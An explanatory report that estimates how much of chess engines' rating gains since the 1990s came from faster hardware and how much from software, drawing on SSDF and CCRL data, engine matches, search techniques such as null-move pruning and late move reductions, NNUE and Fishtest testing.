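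In December 2024, Banks's *Progress over the last 18 years* put Spike 1.1, the winner of CCRL's first amateur championship in 2006, at 2,690 points. It rated Stockfish 17 higher by 950 points, a gain of 53 points a year. Both ratings are for a single processor, so extra cores didn't contribute to the gain.

But Spike wasn't the strongest engine of 2006, so part of the 950-point gain was already available that year to anyone who chose a better program. The leader was Rybka 1.2, which fierz's *Computer chess progress over the last 20 years!* puts at 2,899 points on CCRL's scale. Stockfish 17, at 3,640, is 741 points stronger, a gain of 41 points a year.

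That calculation mixes CCRL ratings from about 2016 and from 2024, which may not match exactly. It can be checked against SSDF's ratings. A reply to Constance in *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware* reproduces SSDF's list of December 2014, on which Rybka 1.2 is 145 points ahead of Spike 1.1 on the same Athlon computer. Subtracting 145 from 950 leaves 805 points, or 45 a year. SSDF ran Rybka on a 32-bit machine, and adding the 30 points that Grace allows for 64-bit software to Rybka's lead would reduce the gain to 43 points a year.

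The total also depends on the rating list. In the thread that Banks started, a forum member called Modern Times pointed out that CEGT already put the improvement above 1,100 points, and that testing groups use different programs to calculate ratings from results.

SSDF's leader gained only 40 points a year between 2006 and 2023, even though SSDF moved to a faster machine twice. Faster hardware clearly helped, since the average program gained 120 points when SSDF changed machines in 2008. Yet if CCRL's figures were taken literally, software would account for the whole gain. The same improvement probably earns fewer points on SSDF's list because its slower games end in more draws, so it is risky to estimate hardware's share by subtracting one list's gain from another's.

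fierz's list of the best engine in each year goes back to 1997. It puts the gain from software at nearly 750 points in 18 years, which is again 41 a year. About half of this comes directly from CCRL, where the leader rose 368 points from 2006 to 2015. For earlier years fierz took SSDF's ratings and added points to make up for slower machines, up to 112 for engines that SSDF had tested on a 200-megahertz Pentium.

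Joost Buijs objected that 112 points was far too little, since the Athlon was more than six times faster than the Pentium. SSDF's ratings partly support him. fierz based the corrections on three programs that had each played on two machines. The 2014 list rates five programs on both the Pentium and its successor, and 14 on both that successor and the Athlon. Their average gains add up to about 160 points, roughly 40 more than fierz's three programs suggest. With this correction, software added about 700 points over the 18 years, or 39 a year. Buijs guessed 450 at most but gave no calculation.

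Buijs also suspected that fierz hadn't corrected the 1997 ratings, because they looked so much like the ones SSDF published that year. SSDF had since lowered its whole scale. Rebel 8, for example, went from 2,519 points on the Pentium in September 1997 to 2,412 on the same machine in the 2014 list.

### The same programs on two machines

Several programs on SSDF's 2014 list have separate ratings on the single-core Athlon and the four-core Q6600. Two engine families have both an old and a new version rated on each machine, so comparing their ratings separates the effect of the program from that of the computer.

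| Program | Athlon | Q6600 | Gain from the faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredder 8 | 2,800 | 2,884 | 84 |
| Shredder 12 | 2,977 | 3,103 | 126 |
| *Gain from the newer Shredder* | 177 | 219 | |
| Deep Fritz 8 | 2,780 | 2,896 | 116 |
| Fritz 12 | 2,948 | 3,092 | 144 |
| *Gain from the newer Fritz* | 168 | 196 | |

A Shredder user who upgraded both the program and the computer gained 303 points. The faster computer accounted for 84 of those points (28%) if it was upgraded first, and 126 (42%) if it was upgraded second. For Fritz, the hardware share was between 37% and 46%. Both newer programs gained more from the faster computer than their predecessors did, but each comparison combines four ratings and has a margin of error of about 45 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

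Deep Rybka 3 was stronger than both Shredder 12 and Fritz 12, with 3,073 points on the Athlon and 3,194 on the Q6600. Replacing Shredder 8, SSDF's leader in 2004, with Deep Rybka 3 and moving to the newer Q6600 added 394 points. Hardware accounted for 21% to 31% of that gain.

The new programs were also rated higher when they had the slower computer. Shredder 12 on the Athlon is 93 points above Shredder 8 on the Q6600, and Fritz 12 on the Athlon is 52 points above Deep Fritz 8 on the Q6600. The Q6600 was about six times faster for a program that made good use of its four cores. The hardware gap would have to be much larger to cancel out the new programs' advantage.

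### Komodo on a phone against Shredder on a desktop

Testers have disagreed about how large a handicap would be fair. In the 2009 thread in which michiguel compared Rybka with Fritz 5.32, Don Dailey wanted to give a ten-year-old program 32 times as much computing power as a new one, because computers that double in speed every two years double five times in ten years. Hyatt wanted to use the 200-fold speed-up he had found with Crafty, but later offered to settle on 100, which happens to be about what an 18-month doubling time gives over ten years. The choice of doubling time would therefore have affected which program won.

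In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) describes a match whose hardware handicap fell between Dailey's and Hyatt's. He had heard two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, claim that ten years of progress in chess engines came entirely from faster computers. So he ran Komodo 8, then the top engine on CCRL's single-core list, on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop with a four-core Intel i7. In Silver's test, Komodo took about 50 times as long on the phone as on the desktop to search the starting position to a depth of 20 plies.

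The engines played six games, with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds per move. Silver chose three openings, and each engine played both sides of each one. Komodo won four games and drew two, for a score of 5–1.

Fifty times the speed is about 5.6 doublings (2^5.6 ≈ 50). That is about 8.5 years of hardware progress at one doubling every 18 months, or 11 years at one every two years. The programs were eight years apart, so Shredder lost despite having at least as much of a hardware advantage as eight years of progress would have provided with either doubling time.

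The 50-fold handicap was much larger than the real gain in desktop computer speed between 2006 and 2014. At the textbook's rates, a single processor became about four times faster over that period. Using four cores instead of one would raise the gain to roughly 12 times, by Crafty's rule of thumb.

Six games are enough to show that Komodo is probably stronger, but too few to show by how much. If the two engines were equal and drew 40% of their games, Komodo would still score 5–1 or better about 3% of the time. A 5–1 score corresponds to a lead of 280 Elo points, but the true lead could easily be under 100.

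The test has other weaknesses:

- The phone version of Komodo could only analyse positions, so Silver entered Shredder's moves by hand and told Komodo when to move. He therefore controlled its thinking time.
- He measured the 50-fold difference with Komodo. Shredder may have made poorer use of four cores, and its real advantage may have been smaller.
- Shredder wasn't the best engine of 2006. It is 82 points below Rybka 1.2 on SSDF's list.
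- ChessBase, which published the article, was selling Komodo 8.

The result fits other ratings. Komodo 8 was rated 3,232 on a single core, and Silver rates Deep Shredder 10 at 2,770 on a slower single-core machine. The software gap was therefore about 460 points. If Komodo still led by 280 points after Shredder's 5.6 doublings, each doubling was worth 32 points. If the true lead was 100, each was worth 64. Both values are well within the usual estimates.

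### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

hippke tested two versions of one engine, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. To estimate how much hardware had improved, hippke picked a good processor costing under $1,000 from each year. Stockfish examines 10 million positions per second on the older one, an Intel i7-4770K, and 78 million on the newer one, an AMD 5950X. Hardware therefore improved about eightfold in eight years. That is three doublings, or one every 2.7 years.

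Both versions then played on the same computer, and hippke gave Stockfish 3 more time until it scored as well as Stockfish 13. It needed about 32 times as much time, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Since 32 is five doublings, eight years of programming improved play as much as doubling the computer's speed five times.

This gives software a doubling time of its own:

**software doubling time = years between the programs ÷ number of doublings the older one needs to draw level.**

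For Stockfish, the doubling time from software is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 years, or 19 months. Over this period, the gain from software came close to doubling every 18 months, while hardware speed took more than two years to double. The hardware and software gains multiply to 8 × 32 = 256. Stockfish 13 on the 2021 processor was as strong as Stockfish 3 would have been on a computer 256 times faster than the 2013 one, which is equivalent to a doubling every year.

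hippke also made a quick check in the other direction, by cutting Stockfish 13's search until it played no better than Stockfish 3. With 10 million nodes per move for the old version, the new one needed only 375,000, or about 27 times fewer. The check consisted of just ten games, but it agrees well with the main result.

To work out the hardware share in rating points, hippke gave Stockfish 3 eight times the computation, which closed 189 points of the gap between the two versions. The size of the gap depends on the opponents. It was 631 points in the Stockfish team's own matches between versions, but 379 on CCRL's list, where both versions play many other engines. The 189 points are 30% of the larger gap and 50% of the smaller one, so hippke credited hardware with 30–50% of the progress.

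These percentages are too high, given the ratings they use. The 631 and 379 points both come from games on equal hardware, so they measure only the software gain. Someone who replaced both the program and the processor would also have gained the 189 points from hardware. Hardware's share is therefore 33% of a 568-point total with CCRL's gap, or 23% of an 820-point total with the Stockfish team's.

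The 631-point gap is also hard to reconcile with hippke's own match. Stockfish 3 gained 63 points from each of the first three doublings and caught up after two more. To close the rest of a 631-point gap, those last two doublings would have had to add 221 points each, though later doublings normally add less than earlier ones. The 379-point gap is more plausible, though it would still require 95 points from each of the last two. Counting doublings instead of rating points gives hardware three out of eight, or 38%. Hardware's share for these two versions and processors was therefore probably between a third and two fifths.

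hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less and expected the result to hold in slower ones. The eightfold hardware gain is also generous, because much of it comes from the AMD chip's 16 cores, compared with four on the Intel chip, and extra cores help less than extra time. A program that used a single core would have seen little more than one doubling in those eight years, against five from software.

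### A 1994 program on a modern computer

Older programs are hard to compare with modern engines, which win nearly every game. hippke matched Stockfish 13 against Rebel 6.0, a leading program of the mid-1990s, and Stockfish won all of the first 1,000 games, which showed that it was stronger but not by how much. hippke then played 1,911 games on a rented server, giving each engine 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move. Rebel drew 18 games, all as White, and lost the rest. From these results, hippke estimated the gap at 941 points, plus or minus 63.

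hippke rated Stockfish 13 at 3,630 on this hardware, which puts Rebel at 2,689. SSDF's 1996 list gives Rebel 2,415 points on a 90-megahertz Pentium, so about 200 times the computation had added 274 points. The whole gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on a modern PC was 1,215 points, and hardware's share was 23%.

The 1996 rating, however, is on SSDF's old scale. The 2014 list gives Rebel 6.0 2,306 points on the same Pentium. Measured from that rating, hardware added 383 of the 1,324 points, or 29%, and each doubling was worth 50 points instead of 36.

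hippke concluded that hardware's share falls as the period gets longer, from about half over ten years to 22% over 25, because each further doubling of speed brings fewer points. Returns do diminish, but much of this contrast comes from the calculations. The Rebel figure divides the hardware gain by the total gain, while the 50% for Stockfish divides it by the software gain alone. If both use the total, and Rebel's rating is on the newer scale, the shares are 29% and 33%.

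The software doubling time is much less certain over such a long period. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes measuring both how little computation the new engine needs to beat the old one and how much the old engine needs to beat the new one. hippke found that Stockfish 13 could match Rebel with about 1/800 of the computation. That is 9.6 doublings in 27 years, or one every 2.8 years.

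Giving Rebel enough extra computation to match the newer program would make the games take far too long to play, but the ratings allow a rough estimate. At 50 points per doubling, Rebel would need about 19 doublings, or half a million times the computation, to make up 941 points. That implies a software doubling time of 1.4 years, which differs by a factor of two from the figure measured in the other direction. Stockfish 3 and 13 gave similar results in both directions, so their figure of 1.6 years is more reliable, but it applies only to the eight years between them.

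### Five engines across 30 years

Laskos's *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years* divides 1987 to 2017 into four parts. For each part, he had a top engine from the start play 100 games against one from the end, on one core of an Intel i7. He then estimated, without playing any games, how many rating points faster processors had added between the same dates. The hardware shares below follow from his figures.

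| Years | Older and newer engine | Newer engine's score | Points from software | Points from hardware (estimated) | Hardware share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | Mephisto Roma, Rebel 6.0 | 64.5% | 100 | 150 | 60% |
| 1994–2002 | Rebel 6.0, Shredder 6 | 80.5% | 250 | 300 | 55% |
| 2002–2009 | Shredder 6, RobboLito | 92% | 420 | 100 | 19% |
| 2009–2017 | RobboLito, Stockfish | 94% | 480 | 70 | 13% |

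Over the 30 years, software added 1,250 points and hardware added 620, or 33% of the total. But hardware contributed more than software until around 2002, after which software contributed four to seven times as much as hardware.

SSDF's ratings support the largest of Laskos's hardware estimates, the 300 points for 1994–2002. SSDF changed machines four times between the 486 computers of the early 1990s and the Athlon. Programs rated on both the old and the new machine gained an average of about 70, 80, 70 and 90 points at these changes, roughly 310 in total.

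The software figures are imprecise. When an engine scores 94% in 100 games, a few more draws or losses change the rating gap considerably, so Stockfish's true lead over RobboLito could be between about 390 and 640 points. The time limits also varied from match to match. Laskos himself noticed that the combined gain from hardware and software was too large. It came to 1,870 points, but he estimated that engines had gained 1,230 on the human rating scale. The top rating on the SSDF list rose 1,483 points over the same years. If both gains are overstated by the same proportion, their shares of the total don't change.

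Laskos also left out much of the recent progress in hardware because he counted only one core. Another forum member, Vinvin, suggested allowing two cores for the 2009 machine and four for the 2017 one. At Grace's 30 to 60 points for each doubling of cores, this would raise hardware's share of the gain to 24–28% for 2002–2009 and 17–21% for 2009–2017, with software still contributing most of the gain in both periods.

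Laskos had played far more games in an earlier test, reported in a discussion with Bob Hyatt. Houdini 1.5a scored 95.9% against Deep Shredder 9 in 3,200 games on equal hardware, a lead of 546 Elo points with a margin of error of 25. Laskos added 20 points because Shredder 9 was slightly stronger than the best engine of 2002. He concluded that software had improved by about 60 points a year over nine years, compared with 35 for hardware.

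Matthew Hull objected that nobody had adapted the old Shredder to modern processors, so it ran more slowly than it could have. Laskos eventually accepted that such changes might make it 80% faster, which he equated to 70 points. He lowered his software estimate to 55 points a year, which makes hardware's share 39%.

These games were also played at a twentieth of a second per move, and fewer than 5% were draws. On CCRL's much slower list, the gap between the same two engines was only about 400 points. Laskos meant his 35 points a year from hardware to apply at normal time limits. If we use CCRL's gap, software added about 47 points a year before any allowance for Hull's objection, and hardware's share of the total gain rises to 43%.

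Hardware accounted for less of the progress in Laskos's tests than he had once expected. When Lee, in *Good question*, asked the same forum to divide the progress since the late 1970s into percentages, Laskos guessed that hardware accounted for about 60% over the whole period and 40% since 2000. In his later matches, hardware's share reached 60% only between 1987 and 1994.

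## Which software advances made engines stronger?

Programmers have made engines stronger mainly by skipping more of the search tree and by evaluating positions more accurately. In tests that switch off one technique at a time, the most valuable ways of skipping moves have been worth roughly 50 to 200 rating points each. Evaluation by neural network has been worth about 250 points. Much of the remaining progress came from a great many small changes, many worth only a point or two.

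### Alpha-beta search

Alpha-beta search, the oldest of these techniques, skips only moves that cannot affect the engine's choice. Suppose an engine can play A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The table gives the value of each resulting position in centipawns, from the engine's point of view.

| Engine's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
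| A | +30 | +50 | +80 | +30 |
| B | −100 | +40 | +200 | −100 |
| C | +10 | +60 | +90 | +10 |

The engine searches all three replies to A and finds that the opponent can limit its score to +30. The first reply to B leads to −100, so B must be worse than A whatever the other two replies lead to, and the engine skips them. The first reply to C rules out that move in the same way. The engine examines five of the nine positions and chooses the same move a full search would.

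The order of the moves matters a great deal. If the engine had examined B first, then C, then A, no reply would have ruled anything out, and it would have examined all nine positions.

We can work out the largest possible saving from what the engine has to prove. To show that it can get at least +30, it needs only one move at each of its own turns, but it must try every reply. To show that it can't get more than +30, it must try all its own moves, but it needs only one good reply to each. If there are *b* moves in every position and the search is *d* plies deep (an even number), each proof takes *b*^(*d*/2) final positions, and the two proofs share one. The total is

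2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1

instead of *b*^*d*. For the small tree above, that is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

With 35 moves per position, a six-ply search has to evaluate about 86,000 final positions instead of 1.8 billion. At Pohl's speed of 500,000 nodes per second, the search would take under a fifth of a second instead of an hour.

At best, then, each extra ply multiplies the work by the square root of 35, or about 5.9. Regan's figure of about 6 for engines that use only these cutoffs is close to that limit, as is Levy and Newborn's estimate.

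Engines save some computation by not working out how bad the rejected moves are. *Useful data* includes a test in which Stockfish 15.1 had to find exact values for several moves instead of only the best one. Doing this for two moves lowered its rating by 97 points, and doing it for five lowered it by 235.

### Searching the best moves first

Alpha-beta search works best when the engine tries the best move first. The engine can't know which move is best before it searches, so programmers use quick ways of guessing. One is to try "killer moves", which ruled out a line in a neighbouring position, because a threat that refutes one bad move often refutes others.

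Iterative deepening, which means searching one ply deeper in each round, also helps, because the engine can start each round with the best move from the previous one. If each ply takes six times as much work as the one before, all the earlier rounds together add only about a fifth to the work of the last.

Engines also save work by reusing earlier results. The moves 1. d4 d5 2. Nf3 lead to the same position as 1. Nf3 d5 2. d4, and such transpositions are common in a search. A transposition table stores each position's value so the engine doesn't have to search it again. Each entry also records the depth of the search, because a shallow result can't replace a deeper one.

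The table has to be fast to be useful. Regan describes the usual method, which assigns a random 64-bit number to each of the 768 combinations of piece and square. The engine combines the numbers for all the pieces on the board into a single code, which it uses to look up the position in the table. A move changes only a few of those numbers, so updating the code takes very little time.

Iterative deepening and the transposition table remain at the core of the 2025 code of Stockfish.

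### Skipping moves that are probably bad

Alpha-beta search saves work while giving the same result as a full search to the same depth. To save much more, programmers had to accept occasional mistakes.

Null-move pruning works because having the move is nearly always an advantage. When one side appears so far ahead that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine can check this quickly by letting the side that is ahead pass its turn. If that side is still far enough ahead after a shallow search, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, so the engine can stop searching the position.

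*Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) gives code for the standard version, in which the engine searches *n* − *R* − 1 plies after the pass, where *n* is the number of plies left and *R* is the reduction. With eight plies left and a reduction of two, it searches five plies after the pass, compared with seven after a real move. If each ply multiplies the work by six, the shorter search takes 1/36 as much work.

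The method fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off passing than making any possible move. Zugzwang is rare in the middle of a game but fairly common in endgames. Some engines therefore check the result with an ordinary search before using it.

Null-move pruning took a long time to develop. A 1975 paper by Adelson-Velskiy, Arlazarov and Donskoy, quoted in the thread where michiguel compared Rybka with Fritz, already describes a "blank move". Hyatt recalled in the same thread that Don Beal was using the idea by about 1986, and that he himself added it to his program Cray Blitz about a month before the 1989 world championship. Programmers are still refining it. In July 2026, ayushthepiro11 changed Stockfish so that the reduction depends on how far ahead a side is (*Dev Builds » 20260710-1819*).

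Late move reductions (LMR) take advantage of good move ordering. If an engine has sorted its moves well, the twentieth move is unlikely to be the best, so the engine searches it less deeply. If the move turns out better than expected, the engine searches it again, traditionally to full depth.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions* gives the formulas that several engines use. For quiet moves, which don't capture anything or promote a pawn, the engine Ethereal uses

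reduction in plies = 0.78 + ln(depth) × ln(moves played) / 2.47,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 12 plies left and 20 moves played, the reduction is 3.8 plies. Another engine, Senpai, reduces the search by a third of the depth after the first six moves, which would be four plies here.

Engines also skip some moves entirely. Stockfish's 2025 code tries (3 + *d*²)/2 moves, where *d* is the number of plies left, before skipping the remaining quiet ones. The limit is twice as high if the position is improving for the side to move. With four plies left, the lower limit is nine moves out of perhaps 35.

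### How selective search changes the value of speed

Regan credits late move reductions with lowering the effective branching factor below 2. He reasons that they have about the same effect as limiting each position to fewer than four moves, and that alpha-beta cutoffs then reduce the factor to less than the square root of four, or 2.

Doubling an engine's speed adds 1/log₂(*b*) plies to its search, where *b* is now the effective branching factor. The table also shows how deep an engine could search with 30 million nodes (one minute at Pohl's speed), assuming that a search of *d* plies takes *b*^*d* nodes.

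| Effective branching factor | Plies from one doubling | Plies from ten doublings | Depth with 30 million nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (every move) | 0.19 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 6 (cutoffs alone) | 0.39 | 3.9 | 9.6 |
| 2 (with reductions) | 1.0 | 10 | 24.8 |

The depth in the last row is realistic, since it is close to the 26 that Stockfish 8 reached on an old PC. Better software has therefore increased the depth gained from faster hardware. A computer a thousand times faster adds about four plies to a search with a branching factor of 6, but ten plies if the factor is 2.

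These depths exaggerate the gain in strength. Searching 12 plies takes 2.2 billion nodes if the branching factor is 6 and only 4,096 if it is 2. If depth were all that mattered, the more selective search would equal 19 doublings of speed. But it skips or shortens most lines and can miss moves that a full search would find, so its effect on strength has to be measured in games.

### What each technique is worth

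Hyatt tested null-move pruning and late move reductions by switching them off in his engine Crafty, and reported the results in a forum thread, *value of LMR and null-move*. Each version played two runs of 30,000 games against the same opponents, and a version's two runs never differed by more than two points.

| Version of Crafty 23.3 | Rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2,704 | |
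| Without null-move pruning | 2,642 | 62 |
| Without late move reductions | 2,587 | 117 |
| Without either | 2,457 | 247 |

Removing both null-move pruning and late move reductions weakened Crafty by more than the sum of the two separate losses, because each technique partly makes up for the absence of the other. The gain from a technique therefore depends on when a programmer adds it. Null-move pruning added 130 points to a version of Crafty that had neither, but only 62 to one that already had late move reductions.

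Hyatt estimated that each doubling of speed was worth 80 points for an older Crafty. At that rate, the total of 247 points equals about three doublings, far fewer than 19. Crafty kept its other shortcuts in this test, so its branching factor may have been below 6 even without these two. But the gap is large enough to show that extra depth from skipping moves is worth much less than the same depth from a full search.

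These values also change as an engine develops. In the 2009 thread, Hyatt had put null-move pruning and late move reductions at about 80 points each when used alone and 120 together. He thought his later work on late move reductions explained part of the increase, but he couldn't explain why null-move pruning had also become more valuable.

Late move reductions seemed to be worth less in Stockfish 1.8. Over 2,379 games, the complete engine was 50 points stronger than a copy without them. The gap was 38 points when Hyatt tested both versions against a group of opponents, and another forum member measured 84 points in a smaller test. Someone in the thread suggested that Stockfish's other shortcuts provided some of the same benefit.

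Hyatt's fast games may also have understated the benefit. Ed Schröder reported in a post that in 15-minute games, the complete Stockfish won 37, drew 56 and lost 7 against the copy without the reductions. That is a lead of 108 rating points, though with only 100 games the true figure could be from about 65 to 155.

Stockfish's developers later ran similar tests on many more features. In *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*, VandeVondele (2018) disabled the main parts of the search one at a time and had each version play 60,000 fast games, which gave a margin of error of about two points. He repeated the tests in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020) with 20,000 games per version.

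| Feature of Stockfish's search | What it does | Points, 2018 | Points, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning at shallow depth | Skips unpromising moves near the end of a line | about 170 | about 200 |
| Singular extensions | Searches deeper when one move is much better than the rest | 60 | |
| Futility pruning | Stops when a side is already ahead by a wide margin | about 30 | about 50 |
| Razoring | Abandons hopeless positions after a quick check | 2 | |

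Only the margins in the code for futility pruning changed between the two tests, and VandeVondele attributed most of the extra value of futility pruning to changes elsewhere in the search. He also found that its value, unlike that of singular extensions, depended on the time limit.

Later estimates in Stockfish's code put null-move pruning at about 22 points, and late move reductions and pruning at shallow depth at about 98 each. The estimate for pruning at shallow depth was half its 2020 value. Such lists help identify which parts of an engine matter most, but adding up the numbers would not give the total gain from software.

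### From hand-written rules to neural networks

For decades, programmers wrote the rules for evaluating positions by hand. Each new rule slowed the evaluation, so it made the engine stronger only if the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of speed. Programmers also had to decide how much weight to give each rule, and Regan notes that they came to do this through massive testing.

Better tuning helps explain the largest jump on SSDF's list. Larry Kaufman tuned Rybka's evaluation by testing it in play, and *The New Chess World Champion* credits his method with helping create the "big leap in strength" from Rybka 2.3.1 to Rybka 3. In a comment on the same article, Mark Lefler, who took over the programming of Komodo, estimated that evaluations had become around ten times more complex in ten years and said that searches had become much more selective.

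Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, added a small neural network called NNUE. The network evaluates a position mainly from where the pieces stand, and developers train it on many example positions instead of choosing the rules by hand.

Running the whole network for every position would be too slow for an engine that examines hundreds of thousands of positions per second. Because a move usually changes the placement of only one or two pieces, the engine keeps the results from the network's first and largest layer and updates only the parts that the move affects.

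The hand-written evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish documentation that *SF wiki exploration* quotes. Developers removed the hand-written evaluation from the code in August 2023. Some of that gap probably developed after 2020, because they kept improving the networks. Stockfish 15.1, for instance, introduced a fifth version of the network's design.

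Even with its shortcut, the network takes longer to run than the old evaluation, so Stockfish examines fewer nodes per second. The 250-point gain presumably already accounts for this slowdown, since engines normally play with equal time. For example, if the network halved Stockfish's speed and doubling the speed added 70 points, the more accurate evaluation would add 320 points and the slower search would subtract 70. Developers also worked on reducing the slowdown. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) includes a chart of speed improvements during NNUE's first year, all measured on the same AMD processor.

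### How Stockfish accepts a change

Most changes to a modern engine affect its strength too little for a programmer to notice by watching it play. Stockfish's developers therefore test each proposed change on Fishtest, a system that plays the changed version against the current one. According to the encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)*, Stockfish improved rapidly in the 12 months after Fishtest was introduced, which took it to the top of all the major rating lists.

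Fishtest does not fix the number of games in advance. After each batch of games, it compares two hypotheses, for example that the change is worth nothing and that it is worth two points. It calculates

LLR = ln(probability of the results if the gain is 2 points / probability if the gain is 0).

The change passes if the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. At +2.94, the results are about 19 times as likely if the change is worth two points as if it is worth nothing. These limits give a worthless change about a 5% chance of passing and a two-point change about a 5% chance of failing. Clear results end a test early, which saves computing time for closer cases.

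A change normally has to pass a second test with longer games. Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20241222-1426*, describes a small adjustment to late move reductions that passed both:

| Test | Games | Wins | Losses | Hypotheses compared | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short games | 109,216 | 28,415 | 27,989 | 0 or 2 points | 1.4 points |
| Long games | 66,918 | 17,073 | 16,694 | 0.5 or 2.5 points | 2.0 points |

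Confirming an improvement of one or two points took more than 176,000 games. The measured gains are probably slightly too high, because lucky results make a change more likely to pass a test. But a worthless change would pass both tests less than once in 400 attempts.

Some accepted changes have almost nothing to do with chess. Next Chess Move's *Adjust null move pruning constants* describes one that replaced a division by 213 with a division by 256. Computers divide faster by powers of two, and the developer adjusted the other numbers to keep the engine's behaviour nearly the same. The change passed after 57,048 short games and 45,960 long ones, and each test measured a gain of 1.4 points.

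Small gains add up between releases. Stockfish's developers reported in the version 16 release notes that it gained up to 50 points over version 15 in games between the two. The Chessprogramming wiki dates those releases to June 2023 and April 2022, so the engine gained up to 42 points a year. If each accepted change had added two points, about 25 changes would have produced the 50-point gain. Stockfish 17 made a similar gain of 46 points.

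By Computer Chess Index's ratings, Stockfish gained an average of 38 points per numbered release from Stockfish 12 to Stockfish 18 at short time limits, and about 23 at very long ones.

### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same approach, rely much more heavily on neural networks than Stockfish does. Their developers trained large networks on games that the programs played against themselves. The network evaluates a position and estimates which moves are worth searching. These engines therefore examine far fewer positions than Stockfish and use much more computation on each.

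The approach soon matched the best traditional engines. By January 2019, Leela could beat Stockfish 8, the version that had played AlphaZero, in a 100-game match. An updated Stockfish then narrowly beat Leela in the final of an engine championship. Stockfish added a neural network, NNUE, in 2020 but kept its alpha-beta search.

Large networks such as Leela's run best on graphics cards, which can do many simple calculations at once, while Stockfish runs on ordinary processors. There is no neutral way to give the two engines equal hardware. Testers could match it by price, electricity use or calculations per second, and each choice could favour a different engine. Counting nodes wouldn't help either, because each of Leela's nodes takes much more computation than one of Stockfish's.

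Leela's narrow lead on SSDF's last list therefore doesn't show which engine has the better software. For the same reason, comparing old and new programs on equal hardware works much better for Stockfish than for Leela, which would be very slow on the kind of machine the older programs ran on.

### Did open-source code speed up progress?

An engine is open source if anyone can read and reuse its code. Stockfish, the best-known example, was developed from Glaurung, an open-source engine that Tord Romstad released in 2004.

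Programmers have said that this sharing helped them a great deal. Grace quotes an interview in which Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, said that two decades earlier a programmer "had to invent every part of a chess engine from zero". He credited Stockfish with inspiring Houdini's method of using several processor threads, and IPPOLIT, another open-source engine, with many of Houdini's search and evaluation techniques. According to Houdini's website, the engine would not be nearly as strong without them.

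Grace doubted that open source had sped up progress overall. Ratings had been flat since Rybka 3, so she saw no recent burst of progress to credit to open source, whatever date one chose for the arrival of good open-source engines.

Her argument weakened after she made it in 2013, because the pause soon ended. The open-source engine Stockfish was at or near the top for much of the time until 2020. But SSDF's ratings only returned to roughly their old pace, and ratings on equal hardware show no clear acceleration either.

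Programming could have advanced faster over time even if ratings rose by a constant number of points per year, because engines now draw so many games that an equally good improvement earns fewer points than it once did. Without shared code, the rise might have slowed. Ratings can't show whether sharing code sped up progress, because nobody knows how quickly engines would have improved if developers had kept everything secret.

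Open source has more clearly changed who can build a strong engine. A newcomer can start from techniques that earlier programmers spent years developing, and volunteers can improve a leading engine without starting their own. The Chessprogramming wiki calls the scientific and social value of strong open-source programs "indisputable", but notes that people who sell chess programs are less enthusiastic. Because a leading engine is free, they have had to work harder on other features or find a different business.

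## Do software gains depend on faster hardware?

Software gains depend partly on faster hardware. A modern chess program plays far better than an old one even on an old computer, but its lead tends to be larger on a fast machine, and developing the program took enormous amounts of computation. Software progress measured by matches on equal hardware therefore includes any gains that programmers couldn't have achieved with slower machines.

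### Christiano's three factors

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano attributed progress in chess engines to three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He thought published data could easily separate the first two, but not the third.

Suppose an old program gains 40 points from each doubling of speed and a new one gains 60. Suppose also that the new computer is about 1,000 times faster than the old one, which is ten doublings.

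| | Old computer | New computer | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,400 | 2,800 | 400 |
| New program | 2,520 | 3,120 | 600 |
| *Gain from software* | 120 | 320 | |

Switching to both a better program and a faster computer adds 720 points. The computer alone would add 400 and the program alone 120. The other 200 appear only when the two are combined, so they can't be credited to either one alone. Software's share of the total is 17% when measured on the old computer and 44% on the faster one.

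The same thing happens if we measure software progress in computation. The old program needs four times as much computation as the new one to play at 2,400 points, and 256 times as much to play at 3,120 points. Better software is therefore worth two doublings of computation at the lower level and eight at the higher one. Christiano therefore proposed testing at both levels. The test at the lower level measures how much programs have improved at the task the old one was written for, and the test at the higher level also includes the gain from adapting to faster machines.

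Real engines show a similar pattern over long periods. Stockfish 13's advantage over Rebel 6.0 was worth about ten doublings at Rebel's level and roughly 19 at Stockfish 13's. For Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which are only eight years apart, the two measurements were nearly equal.

hippke explained one way that programs become adapted to fast machines, in the comments on *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish's developers do most of their testing in very fast games, but on modern computers even those allow a few million nodes per move. hippke thought that nobody tries to improve the engine's play with much smaller searches. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 would need about eight minutes to examine three million nodes.

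### Stockfish 8 on a 1994 computer

hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated how well a modern engine would have played on the computers of the past. It used Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016 and has no neural network. hippke ran 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of Stockfish 8 and a series of older engines, then matched each amount of computation to a historical processor by the number of instructions it could execute per second.

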